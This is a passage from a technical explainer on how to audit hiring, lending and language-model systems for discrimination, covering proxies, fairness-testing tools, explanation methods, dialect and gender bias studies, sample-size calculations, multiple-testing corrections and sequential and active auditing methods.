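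| | Approved in the North | Approved in the South | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 560 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
| Black applicants | 140 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

The model never receives an applicant's race, so changing it alters none of the 2,000 decisions. But two groups with the same incomes have approval rates that differ by 18 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.72.

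An auditor who suspects the postcode can swap that instead. The decision then changes for everyone who earns between $30,000 and $45,000, which is 600 of the 2,000 applicants. This 30% flip rate shows that the postcode matters, but the auditor also needs to know where each group lives to work out whom it harms. Living in the North raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and white applicants are 60 points more likely to live there, so the racial gap in approval rates is 0.6 × 30 = 18 points. If both groups were equally likely to live in the North, the same rule would produce no racial gap.

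The swap worked because the auditor guessed the right proxy. A real lender may use dozens of inputs that each carry a little information about race.

### Removing race from the other inputs

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, developed a method that doesn't require a guess. They reasoned that the inputs carry information about race to the extent that someone could predict race from them. The auditor therefore alters the inputs just enough to make that prediction impossible, and sees what happens to the outputs. The procedure has four steps:

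1. Choose the feature to remove, such as race, and find a dataset that records it along with the model's inputs.
2. Alter every other input so that it has the same distribution in each group. For a number such as income, give people who hold the same rank in their own groups the same value. If the median white applicant earns $50,000 and the median Black applicant $40,000, both now earn $45,000. For a category such as postcode, reassign as few people as possible until every group has the same shares.
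3. Submit the altered data to the same model, without retraining it.
4. Compare the model's accuracy before and after. The drop is the feature's indirect influence.

This comparison is noisy if the model is inaccurate to begin with. In that case, Adler and colleagues measure how often the new outputs match the model's original outputs, which also means the auditor doesn't need to know the true outcomes.

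In the lender example the incomes already match, so only the postcodes need to change. The auditor moves 300 white applicants to the South and 300 Black applicants to the North, so that each group is split evenly between the two. This reduces the accuracy of guessing race from postcode from 80% to 50%. If the people moved have typical incomes, the model now approves 550 applicants from each group and changes 180 of its 2,000 decisions. Race therefore has an indirect influence of 9 points, although its direct influence is zero.

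The researchers tested the method on artificial data in which three features, A, B and C, carried identical information. They trained a decision tree that used only A. An earlier method for detecting direct influence attributed all the influence to A. With the new procedure, removing any one of the three features cut the tree's accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing. The procedure therefore finds proxies but doesn't identify which input the model uses, which the auditor can learn by altering one input at a time.

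A high score doesn't prove unfairness either. Suppose white applicants did earn more, and a lender considered only income. Step 2 would lower white applicants' incomes and raise Black applicants', some decisions would change, and the auditor would record an indirect influence of race. But querying the system can't determine whether income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

A low score can also be wrong, because the procedure alters each input separately. For example, if half of each racial group lives in the North and half of each group rents, neither fact alone reveals a person's race. But if all the white northerners own their homes and all the Black northerners rent, the two facts together do. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the procedure removes all of a feature's influence.

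They also tried the method on COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. Because they couldn't query it, they used ProPublica's records to train two models to predict whether COMPAS scored a defendant low, medium or high, based on ten facts including race. Each model got 63% of the scores right. Removing race lowered one model's accuracy by 24 points and the other's by only 6. Since the models were wrong more than a third of the time and differed this much in how race affected their accuracy, they provide little evidence about COMPAS itself. The researchers presented the exercise as a demonstration.

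### Generating tests automatically

An auditor can also have a program generate the test cases. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that does this using only a list of the system's inputs and their permitted values. Themis calculates a causal discrimination score, which is the share of all possible inputs for which at least one change to the chosen attributes alone would change the output. For an attribute with two values, this is the flip rate.

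Themis generates a random applicant and submits it. It then tries other values of the chosen attribute until the output changes or no values remain. It repeats this with new applicants until the estimate is precise enough, and stores every output so that it never submits the same input twice.

Themis can also search for attributes that the auditor had not considered. A system with 13 inputs has 8,191 possible combinations of inputs to test, so Themis skips those it doesn't need. If changing race alone alters the output for 80% of applicants, then changing race, age or both must alter it for at least 80%. Once the effect of race exceeds the auditor's threshold, Themis can therefore skip every larger combination that includes race. The researchers report that this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, but a few extreme cases inflate that figure. The geometric mean, which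 is less sensitive to extremes, was 26.

Themis was tested on 20 classifiers that predicted people's income or credit rating. Twelve were trained with methods designed to prevent discrimination by race or sex, but several of these still did badly. One decision tree, trained to be fair by sex, gave men and women favourable outputs at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart. But changing the person's sex altered the output for 11.27% of the invented people. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, as they did for race in GPT-5.4-mini.

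The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race. Classifiers trained on the same census data without any fairness correction all scored below 3%. Another system, which its designers had corrected for race, scored 0.08% on race and 34.50% on sex. In both systems, correcting one bias may have created another, so an auditor should retest every attribute after a developer corrects for one.

Themis would give the postcode lender a score of zero for race, meaning it found no bias. Because it draws each input at random, its invented Black applicants are as likely to live in the North as its white ones, which removes the link between race and postcode that causes the harm. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap in group rates can never exceed the causal score, but only when the test covers all possible inputs evenly. The proof doesn't apply to the lender's real applicants, among whom the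 gap is 18 points and the causal score is zero. Themis can measure this gap if the auditor supplies a realistic sample of applicants, and the researchers call the result "apparent discrimination".

Random generation can also produce people who couldn't realistically exist, such as a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate. A high score over such inputs may be a poor measure of how the system treats real applicants.

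Later generators use the outputs they have already seen to choose their next queries. Aequitas, a tool from 2018, starts with random inputs, and when it finds one whose output depends on the protected attribute, it tries many small variations of that input. Such inputs tend to cluster, so this finds more of them with the same number of queries. Other tools fit a simple model to the outputs collected so far and use it to pick inputs that are likely to get a different kind of decision. These tools are better at finding examples of bias, but because they choose inputs to expose it, the share of their tests that fail doesn't estimate how often the system discriminates.

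### Which inputs drove a decision

To find out what caused one suspicious decision, an auditor can use LIME or Shapley values, two common methods that work without access to the model's internals. Both alter the inputs, collect the new outputs and use them to calculate a weight for each feature.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. The software makes many altered copies of an input, submits them to the system being audited, and fits a simple formula that predicts the outputs, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. With a résumé, each copy might lack a few random words. If the score tends to rise when "women's" is missing, that word gets a negative weight. The weights describe the system's behaviour only near that one résumé, and they depend on how the software makes the copies and measures closeness.

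Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who earns $40,000 and lives in the South. The lender approves 55% of all 2,000 applicants, so the two features must together account for a drop from 55% to 0%.

The auditor fixes the features one at a time. If everyone earned $40,000 but kept their own postcode, the model would approve the half who live in the North, or 50%. If everyone lived in the South but kept their own income, it would approve 40%. With both features fixed, it would approve nobody. How much each feature seems to matter depends on which one the auditor fixes first, so the Shapley value averages over both orders:

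| | Contribution of income | Contribution of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income fixed first | 50 − 55 = −5 | 0 − 50 = −50 |
| Postcode fixed first | 0 − 40 = −40 | 40 − 55 = −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −22.5 | −32.5 |

The two values add up to −55, the whole fall. The postcode did more to sink this application than the income did.

If the auditor adds race as a third feature, its value is zero, because changing it never alters the output. Another version of the calculation fills in the other features with values typical of people who share the features already fixed, instead of leaving them as they were. Fixing "Black" then makes a southern postcode more likely and lowers the expected approval rate from 55% to 46%, so race gets a nonzero value. Both versions are in use, so a finding that race had "no influence" means little unless the auditor specifies which version produced it.

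Even a correct set of weights can mislead a reader who doesn't know which features are proxies. Adler and colleagues describe an analysis of census data by Datta and others, who used a related game-theoretic measure. The analysis ranked marital status first in influence and sex ninth, but it also identified marital status as a proxy for sex. A company can also design a biased model so that these methods produce harmless-looking explanations of it.

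### Dialect as a proxy

The methods above work best on tabular data. Language models receive free text, where the proxy may be the way a person writes.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them in prompts that never mentioned race. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, much as "he be working late" means "he is usually working late".

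The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for about 28% of the speakers of African American English and 23% of the others.

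When the researchers asked the newer models directly about Black people, the answers were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about Black people without removing the prejudice against the dialect. A company that tested only with racial labels would have missed this prejudice.

These models date from 2019 to 2023, and current ones may give different verdicts. Tonneau and colleagues included dialect in their 2026 comparison of signals and found that different signals often gave opposite racial gaps. A result with names is therefore weak evidence about dialect, and vice versa. Dialect matters most in systems that process people's own words, such as chatbots and video interview tools. It probably matters less in résumé screening, since most applicants write résumés in standard English.

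Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. Awards normally help an applicant, so an auditor who only removed statements about disability would not have thought to test them.

### Résumés that AI wrote

Developers have tried to remove such clues from résumés. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes removing names and email addresses first, then words such as "waitress", then hobbies, then any other features that predict gender, and finally the part of the text's numerical representation that corresponds to gender. Each stage can also remove useful information about the applicant, so the paper examines how well a screener still works afterwards. Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* reports that researchers who studied how ChatGPT rates CVs found it nearly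 impossible to hide gender in one. Parenthood was one of the proxies they examined.

Many applicants now have a language model write their résumés, which gives gender another way to affect hiring. *Automating inequality?*, a paper published on 16 November 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), tested both the writing and the screening of résumés. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2.

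The researchers then removed the direct references to gender and trained a classifier to predict it from the remaining text, which it did correctly 81% of the time. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers had assigned gender at random, so real differences between men's and women's careers can't explain these results.

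The classifier relies on the same principle as Adler and colleagues' procedure, that if someone can predict gender from the remaining text, the text still contains information about gender. But a screener might not use that information, so the researchers had the models score the résumés and separated two possible causes of a gap in scores. Changing only the stated gender on the same résumé altered its score, and so did the wording that the models had chosen for each gender. A woman could therefore lose points both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it.

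The gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero when averaged over all the occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where more than 80% of workers are women, women scored higher by about the same amount.

Even a difference of 2.7% can change who is selected, because many applicants have scores close to the cutoff. When the researchers simulated a first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through. An employer with a different cutoff would see a different gap. The experiments used only English and the American labour market, and did not follow anyone through a real hiring process.

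Gender differences in salary advice showed less sign of cancelling out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the prompt gave a name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 recommended more for them.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He said many companies rely on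 instructions of this kind.

Other studies support the finding that wording itself matters. Keita and colleagues found that replacing female-coded descriptions with male-coded ones raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and prompt they tested. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender, made the women younger and less experienced, and then gave their résumés lower scores. A paired test of the scoring alone would miss the bias in how ChatGPT wrote the résumés, because the auditor would give both applicants the same experience.

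### Why average gaps can hide gaps in particular jobs

Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies of AI hiring disagreed. If a model favours women for some jobs and men for others, the overall result depends on which jobs the auditor picks.

Two other studies found the same pattern. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 real job advertisements. Most models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs. They called women back less often in male-dominated occupations and more often in those associated with women. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) built more than 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck-driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, and men's CVs for nursing or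 primary school teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's.

The explanation probably doesn't cover every disagreement. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes tests of three models in nine occupations, where the gaps did not necessarily follow existing disparities in the workforce. An auditor therefore can't infer the direction of a bias from employment statistics and has to test each occupation. An average across jobs can't replace those tests either. Gao and colleagues detected no gender gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but their result covers a pool of entry-level jobs, so opposite gaps in different jobs could have cancelled out.

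### Groups formed by combining attributes

Averages hide gaps between people in the same way. The screener described earlier had equal selection rates by race and by sex, but it selected fewer Black women than white women.

Small penalties can also add up. Suppose a screener deducts six points for a Black name and six for a woman's name, and selects anyone left with at least 60 for an interview. The auditor takes a white man's résumé that scores 70 and changes one attribute at a time. The white woman scores 64 and gets an interview, and so does the Black man. The auditor sees no changed decisions and passes the system. But a Black woman with the same résumé would score 58 and be rejected. Testing all four versions would have caught this, as would starting from a Black woman's résumé.

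Real results can be harder to predict. In the study that Brookings describes, the models favoured men's names in 51.9% of 27 tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no difference in the remaining 37%. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* puts the preference for men at nearly 90%, apparently by counting the tests with no difference as favouring men. The models favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men fared worst, although adding the two biases together would suggest that Black women would. The models never favoured Black men over white men.

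VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) also urges employers to consider combined groups, based on a study of five leading models. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, one of these, a GPT model, scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. If Black women gain about as much as Black men lose, a test of race alone will not detect either effect.

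Themis can search for such combinations, but its score is easy to misread. Galhotra and colleagues report that one classifier scored only 0.05% on race but 98.1% on country and race together. The definition of the score makes it almost impossible for this gap to come from a hidden bias against particular combinations. If changing race hardly ever alters the output, whatever the country, then when two people differ in both and get different outputs, the difference must almost always be due to country. Country alone should therefore have scored nearly 98%. Yet country is not on the researchers' list of sensitive attributes that scored at least 5% by themselves for this classifier. The figures are hard to reconcile, and an auditor shouldn't cite them as evidence of combined discrimination.

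A sounder check is to compare the combined score with the separate ones. If changing only race alters 5% of decisions, changing only sex alters 4%, and changing either or both alters 15%, then at least 6% of decisions change only when race and sex are changed together.

Combining attributes quickly increases the number of groups to test. Tamkin and colleagues' nine ages, three genders and five races make 135 combinations, and testing each in 98 occupations would take 13,230 queries. An auditor who can't test them all can start with the groups that earlier audits found at a disadvantage or that applicants have complained are treated unfairly.

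The auditor can also search test results for biases they didn't think to check for. After running paired tests on a broad sample of cases, the auditor records the details of each case and which version, if either, did better. A small decision tree can then split the cases into groups whose results differ most. It might find, for example, that the screener prefers men mainly among applicants over 50 for technical jobs. Because this method compares many possible groups and keeps the most extreme, some will look biased by chance alone. The auditor should treat any bias found this way as a suspicion and test for it again on new résumés.

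## How many cases and queries an audit needs

The number of new résumés that second test needs depends mainly on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. An auditor who uses too few will probably miss a real gap and may then wrongly report that the system is fair.

### Sample size for two groups

Suppose a screener selects about half of all applicants, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups' selection rates. In the z-test for an outcome audit, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall short about half the time. For the test to detect the gap 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

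With n applicants in each group and a selection rate of p, the standard error is √[2p(1 − p)/n]. Setting the gap d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 9,800 applicants per group.

With only 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the auditor would detect this 2-point gap about 15% of the time. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the required sample. A 1-point gap takes 39,200 applicants per group, while a 5-point gap takes about 1,600. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the sample needed for the 2-point gap from 9,800 to about 13,100 per group.

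The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble the people the system will judge, and that the auditor makes one comparison at a significance level fixed in advance. It also assumes that the groups are the same size, which is rarely true of real applicant pools. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group B, the auditor needs about 5,400 people from B and 49,000 from A to get the same precision.

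*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) covers unequal groups and extends the calculations to error rates. Error rates usually need more data because each is calculated from only some of the cases. A false negative rate, for example, uses only the people to whom the event happens. If it happens to 30% of each group, an audit that needs 9,800 such people per group has to sample nearly 33,000 per group.

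Auditors with small samples can also combine them. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that each auditor query the system separately and share only summary statistics, which are enough to calculate a demographic parity gap across all their cases.

### Why paired tests need fewer queries

In a paired test, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(q/n), where q is the share of discordant pairs and n is now the number of pairs, so the formula becomes n = 7.84 × q / d². In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8% of pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.02², or about 1,100 pairs. That is fewer than 2,300 queries, compared with 19,600 for two separate groups.

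If a screener selects half of all applicants, two unrelated applicants receive different decisions 50% of the time. Setting q to 50% in the paired formula gives 9,800 again, so the entire reduction comes from the lower discordant share.

How much pairing reduces the sample size varies by model. In the same study, the discordant share ranged from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, so detecting a 2-point gap would take about 450 to 3,000 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo selected 91% of applicants rather than half, and at that rate an unpaired test would need only about 3,200 people per group, so pairing reduced the requirement for that model by a factor of about three rather than nine. An auditor can run a few hundred pairs first to estimate the discordant share, then calculate how many the main test needs.

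### When 1,000 pairs are worth only 170

These formulas count independent pairs, but auditors often reuse material. Suppose an auditor writes 20 résumés and tests each with 50 pairs of names. Results from the same résumé tend to be similar, so the 1,000 pairs contain less information than 1,000 different résumés would. If there are m pairs per résumé and r is the correlation between results from the same résumé, then

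effective number of pairs = total pairs / [1 + (m − 1)r].

If the correlation between results from the same résumé is r = 0.1, the 1,000 pairs from 20 résumés give about as much information as 170 independent pairs. Adding more names would hardly help, because 20 résumés can never give more information than 20/0.1 = 200 independent pairs.

Reusing a few names limits an audit in the same way, however many résumés it includes.

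A clustered interval accounts for this by treating each résumé as one unit. The simplest way to calculate one is to average the differences within each résumé and use the 20 averages. The adjustment made little difference for Gao and colleagues, who used each job advertisement for only four pairs. An auditor who reuses both résumés and names has to allow for both kinds of repetition. Clustered intervals are often too narrow when there are few clusters, so writing more résumés is better than correcting for having too few.

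Random variation in a model's answers also increases the sample an auditor needs. If a chatbot answers "yes" to a borderline résumé 60% of the time, two identical queries will get different answers 48% of the time. These differences favour neither group on average, but they raise the share of discordant pairs.

Repeating each query and averaging the answers reduces this noise. Suppose the difference within a pair has a variance of 0.12, of which 0.02 comes from the name mattering more for some résumés than for others and 0.10 from randomness in the answers. With one run of each query, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,350 pairs (7.84 × 0.12 / 0.02²), or 4,700 queries. With five runs, the variance falls to 0.02 + 0.10/5 = 0.04, so the auditor needs only about 780 pairs, but 7,800 queries.

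Repeated runs therefore reduce the number of résumés an audit needs, but not the number of queries. They are worthwhile when cases are expensive, for example if a doctor has to write each one. Five answers about one résumé still count as one case. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated each answer as fixed, but repeating a few hundred queries to check that the answers stay the same is safer.

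### Testing many groups or jobs

If an auditor runs eight independent tests, one per job and each at the 5% level, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm even when the system is fair in every job. Two common corrections address this problem in different ways.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/8 = 0.00625. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 0.05/8, the second with 2 × 0.05/8, and so on:

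| p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | Both |
| 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 | Neither |
| 0.12 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 | Neither |
| 0.27 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 | Neither |
| 0.62 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | Neither |

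The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags every result up to the largest p-value that meets its cutoff. The auditor therefore flags the result with a p-value of 0.020, even though it misses its cutoff, because the next p-value, 0.024, meets its cutoff. Five jobs would be significant without a correction, compared with four under Benjamini-Hochberg and one under Bonferroni.

Both corrections make real disparities easier to miss. If each test had 80% power at the 5% level, the Bonferroni cutoff would reduce it to about 53%. Restoring it to 80% would take 63% more data, or about 16,000 applicants per group instead of 9,800. With Benjamini-Hochberg, the loss of power depends on the results of the other tests. In this example its cutoff is 0.025, which gives a power of about 71%.

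Bonferroni suits an audit in which every flagged job could lead to an accusation. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search whose results the auditor will test again, though its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. The choice can change the findings. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found for Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041) were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept the Grok gap, with a cutoff of 0.032, and dropped the Gemini gap, with a cutoff of 0.036.

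### Checking results as they arrive

All these calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size and analyses the results once. An auditor who checks the p-value five times at equal intervals, stopping if it falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a fair system eventually.

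Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, have the auditor place imaginary bets that the system is unfair. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1, then looks at one decision from each group and calculates

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)],

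where 1 means "interview" and 0 means "reject". With a stake of 0.2, the first five rounds might look like this:

| Round | Man | Woman | Multiply by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The auditor concludes that the system is unfair if the wealth ever reaches 20. If the screener selects men and women equally often, gains and losses of 20% are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1 however long the audit runs. If more than one in 20 such audits stopped at a wealth of 20, the average would exceed 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks.

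Suppose the screener interviews 50% of men and 36% of women. With a stake of 0.2, the wealth typically grows by about 1.8% per round and reaches 20 after about 170 rounds on average. A fixed sample with 80% power would need about 190 people per group if the auditor guessed the gap correctly, so betting would save little. It would save far more if the auditor had planned for a 2-point gap, which requires 9,800 people per group.

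But the stake has to suit the gap. If the gap were 2 points, a constant stake of 0.2 would usually lose money. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each round using only earlier results, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5. This also lets the auditor bet in either direction. The average number of rounds still rises slightly faster than 1/d² as the gap d shrinks, so small gaps still take many rounds to detect.

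In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests. Repeating a test without correction was occasionally faster, but only with a very high false alarm rate. Halving the significance level for each new batch of data limited false alarms but took longer to detect unfairness. Betting also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, so it is suitable for monitoring a system that its owner keeps updating.

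The betting test can find unfairness but cannot certify fairness, because low wealth may just mean the auditor has seen too few cases. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a test that can stop with a verdict of fair or unfair. They tested models that predict income and counted a gap of up to 5 points between men and women as fair. The test found gaps of 17 points after about 200 queries in every run. Gaps of about 9 points took more than 2,300 queries on average, and over a quarter of the runs reached no verdict within 4,000.

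A fixed sample of 4,000 gave the right answer about those 9-point gaps in at least 95% of runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also acknowledge that their stopping thresholds do not guarantee exact error rates. Their test is useful for finding large violations with a smaller sample, but an auditor should plan for a full sample when the gap may be close to the legal limit.

Zhou and colleagues extended betting to auditors who also choose which cases to test as they go. Suppose a system should be right at least 80% of the time in every sizeable group, and the auditor suspects that its accuracy in one group is only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Five wrong answers in a row would raise the wealth to 32, enough to reject the system. The bets remain valid if the auditor switches to another group partway through.

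In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the system failed needed only 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with less effective search plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Passing such an audit therefore shows only that the auditor's search did not find a failure.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next query

In active auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose queries that will narrow down the size of the gap. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income reaches a cutoff, which is a whole number of thousands of dollars from 1 to 128. The auditor submits an applicant who earns $64,000. If the lender approves, the cutoff is $64,000 or less, which rules out half the possibilities. By halving the remaining possibilities with each query, the auditor finds the cutoff in seven queries. The auditor can then calculate any group's approval rate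 from income data without more queries.

The auditor may not need all seven queries. After four, eight possible cutoffs remain. If they all imply a racial gap between 9 and 10 points, the auditor can report 9.5 points and be wrong by at most half a point.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalised this idea. The auditor keeps track of every model consistent with the answers so far, a set called the version space, and stops when the largest and smallest gaps among these models are close enough, reporting the midpoint. Making an estimate ten times more precise takes 100 times as many queries with random sampling, but only three or four additional queries in the lender example.

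Their best method chooses each query to minimise the number still needed in the worst case. It takes too much computation for realistic models, so they also designed a practical randomised version. Both methods require the auditor to know what family of models the company uses. If the lender also secretly considered postcodes, the seven queries could give a precise but wrong answer.

For language models, the family is far too large to track. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two small models to imitate the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then submits the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process.

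Researchers measured how much a system's ability to rank correct cases above incorrect ones differed between groups. For a toxic-comment detector they had deliberately biased, estimating this gap to within 0.02 took 5,956 queries with random sampling balanced across groups and 144 with their own method. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, it took 1,748 queries with random sampling and 340 with their method.

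The method does not always save this many queries. At a looser precision of 0.05, it needed 148 queries for GPT-4.1-mini instead of 212. For the first 100 to 120 queries, it was less accurate than random sampling. Hartmann and colleagues warn that their intervals have no guarantee when the small models differ in design from the system being audited, as they usually will.

Actively chosen queries are also not a representative sample, so the auditor can't apply an ordinary z-test to the answers. The method works only if the auditor can submit queries in stages. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider audits in which the company receives every query at once, so earlier answers can't guide later queries.

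### Bias probes

An auditor who narrows down the version space far enough has in effect copied the company's model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, tried to measure the gap between groups without copying the model. In their method, the auditor submits one person from each group and the company returns only the difference between the decisions. For two groups, the answer is +1 if the company approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if both get the same decision. The average answer equals the difference in approval rates, however the auditor pairs them.

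A bias probe is a function that predicts the audited system's answers. The algorithm, called ALeBi, starts with a set of candidate probes and draws people at random from each group. If all the candidates predict the same answer for a person, it skips the query. Otherwise it submits the query and discards every candidate that predicted wrongly. At the end it uses any remaining candidate to calculate the gap.

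The researchers prove that, with a probability the auditor chooses, the final probe is wrong for at most a chosen share ε of cross-group combinations. For two groups, the estimated gap is then wrong by at most 2ε. A candidate may differ from a reference candidate on only one combination, and then only a query on that combination reveals the difference. The number of queries depends partly on how many such combinations there can be. If that number is limited, high precision takes relatively few extra queries, but if it is unlimited, choosing queries actively is not guaranteed to reduce how many are needed.

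Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on models they had trained on three datasets, including the COMPAS records. After 1,000 queries, it usually estimated the gap more accurately than direct sampling or reconstructing the model, although reconstruction sometimes had no error because it found the exact model in a finite list. On COMPAS, ALeBi's error was about 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Auditors don't need that much precision, but ALeBi also showed that the disparity in the COMPAS data was larger for non-white people with several previous arrests.

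The evidence on confidentiality is weaker. The researchers prove that finding a small set of cross-group queries that would identify any model in a list is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. That result doesn't rule out making a good approximate copy. In their experiments, they also treat the answers as revealing no individual decisions, but an answer of +1 can only mean that the company approved the first person and rejected the second. If a lender approves 64% of one group and 46% of the other, the answers reveal both decisions for 51% of randomly matched cross-group pairs.

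Ajarra and Basu describe a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably. Hiding individual decisions limits what the auditor can measure. With random matching, approval rates of 64% and 46% produce the same shares of +1, 0 and −1 differences as rates of 54% and 36%. The gap is 18 points in both cases, but the impact ratio is 0.72 in the first and 0.67 in the second. The company also has to build an interface that returns these differences, and the auditor has to trust that the interface calculates them from the decisions real applicants would receive.

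## Checking whether the test itself produced the result

An audit with plenty of cases can still mislead, because the way an auditor asks a question can create or hide a gap between groups. Published audits of language models disagree about which groups the models favour. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities, and Gaebler and colleagues found much the same for most of the models they tested. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists four other studies that found the opposite. At least three of them tested GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues also tested.

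Lukk describes a study by Nghiem and colleagues in which the same two models preferred candidates with women's names when choosing from a group, but offered women lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time.

These audits tested different models, signalled race and sex differently, and gave different amounts of background. In some, the model had to answer yes or no, and in others it had to give a score, a ranking or a salary. Some showed the model one candidate and others showed several. Comparing audits that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered, so researchers have begun to vary these choices one at a time.

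### Rating, ranking and dividing money

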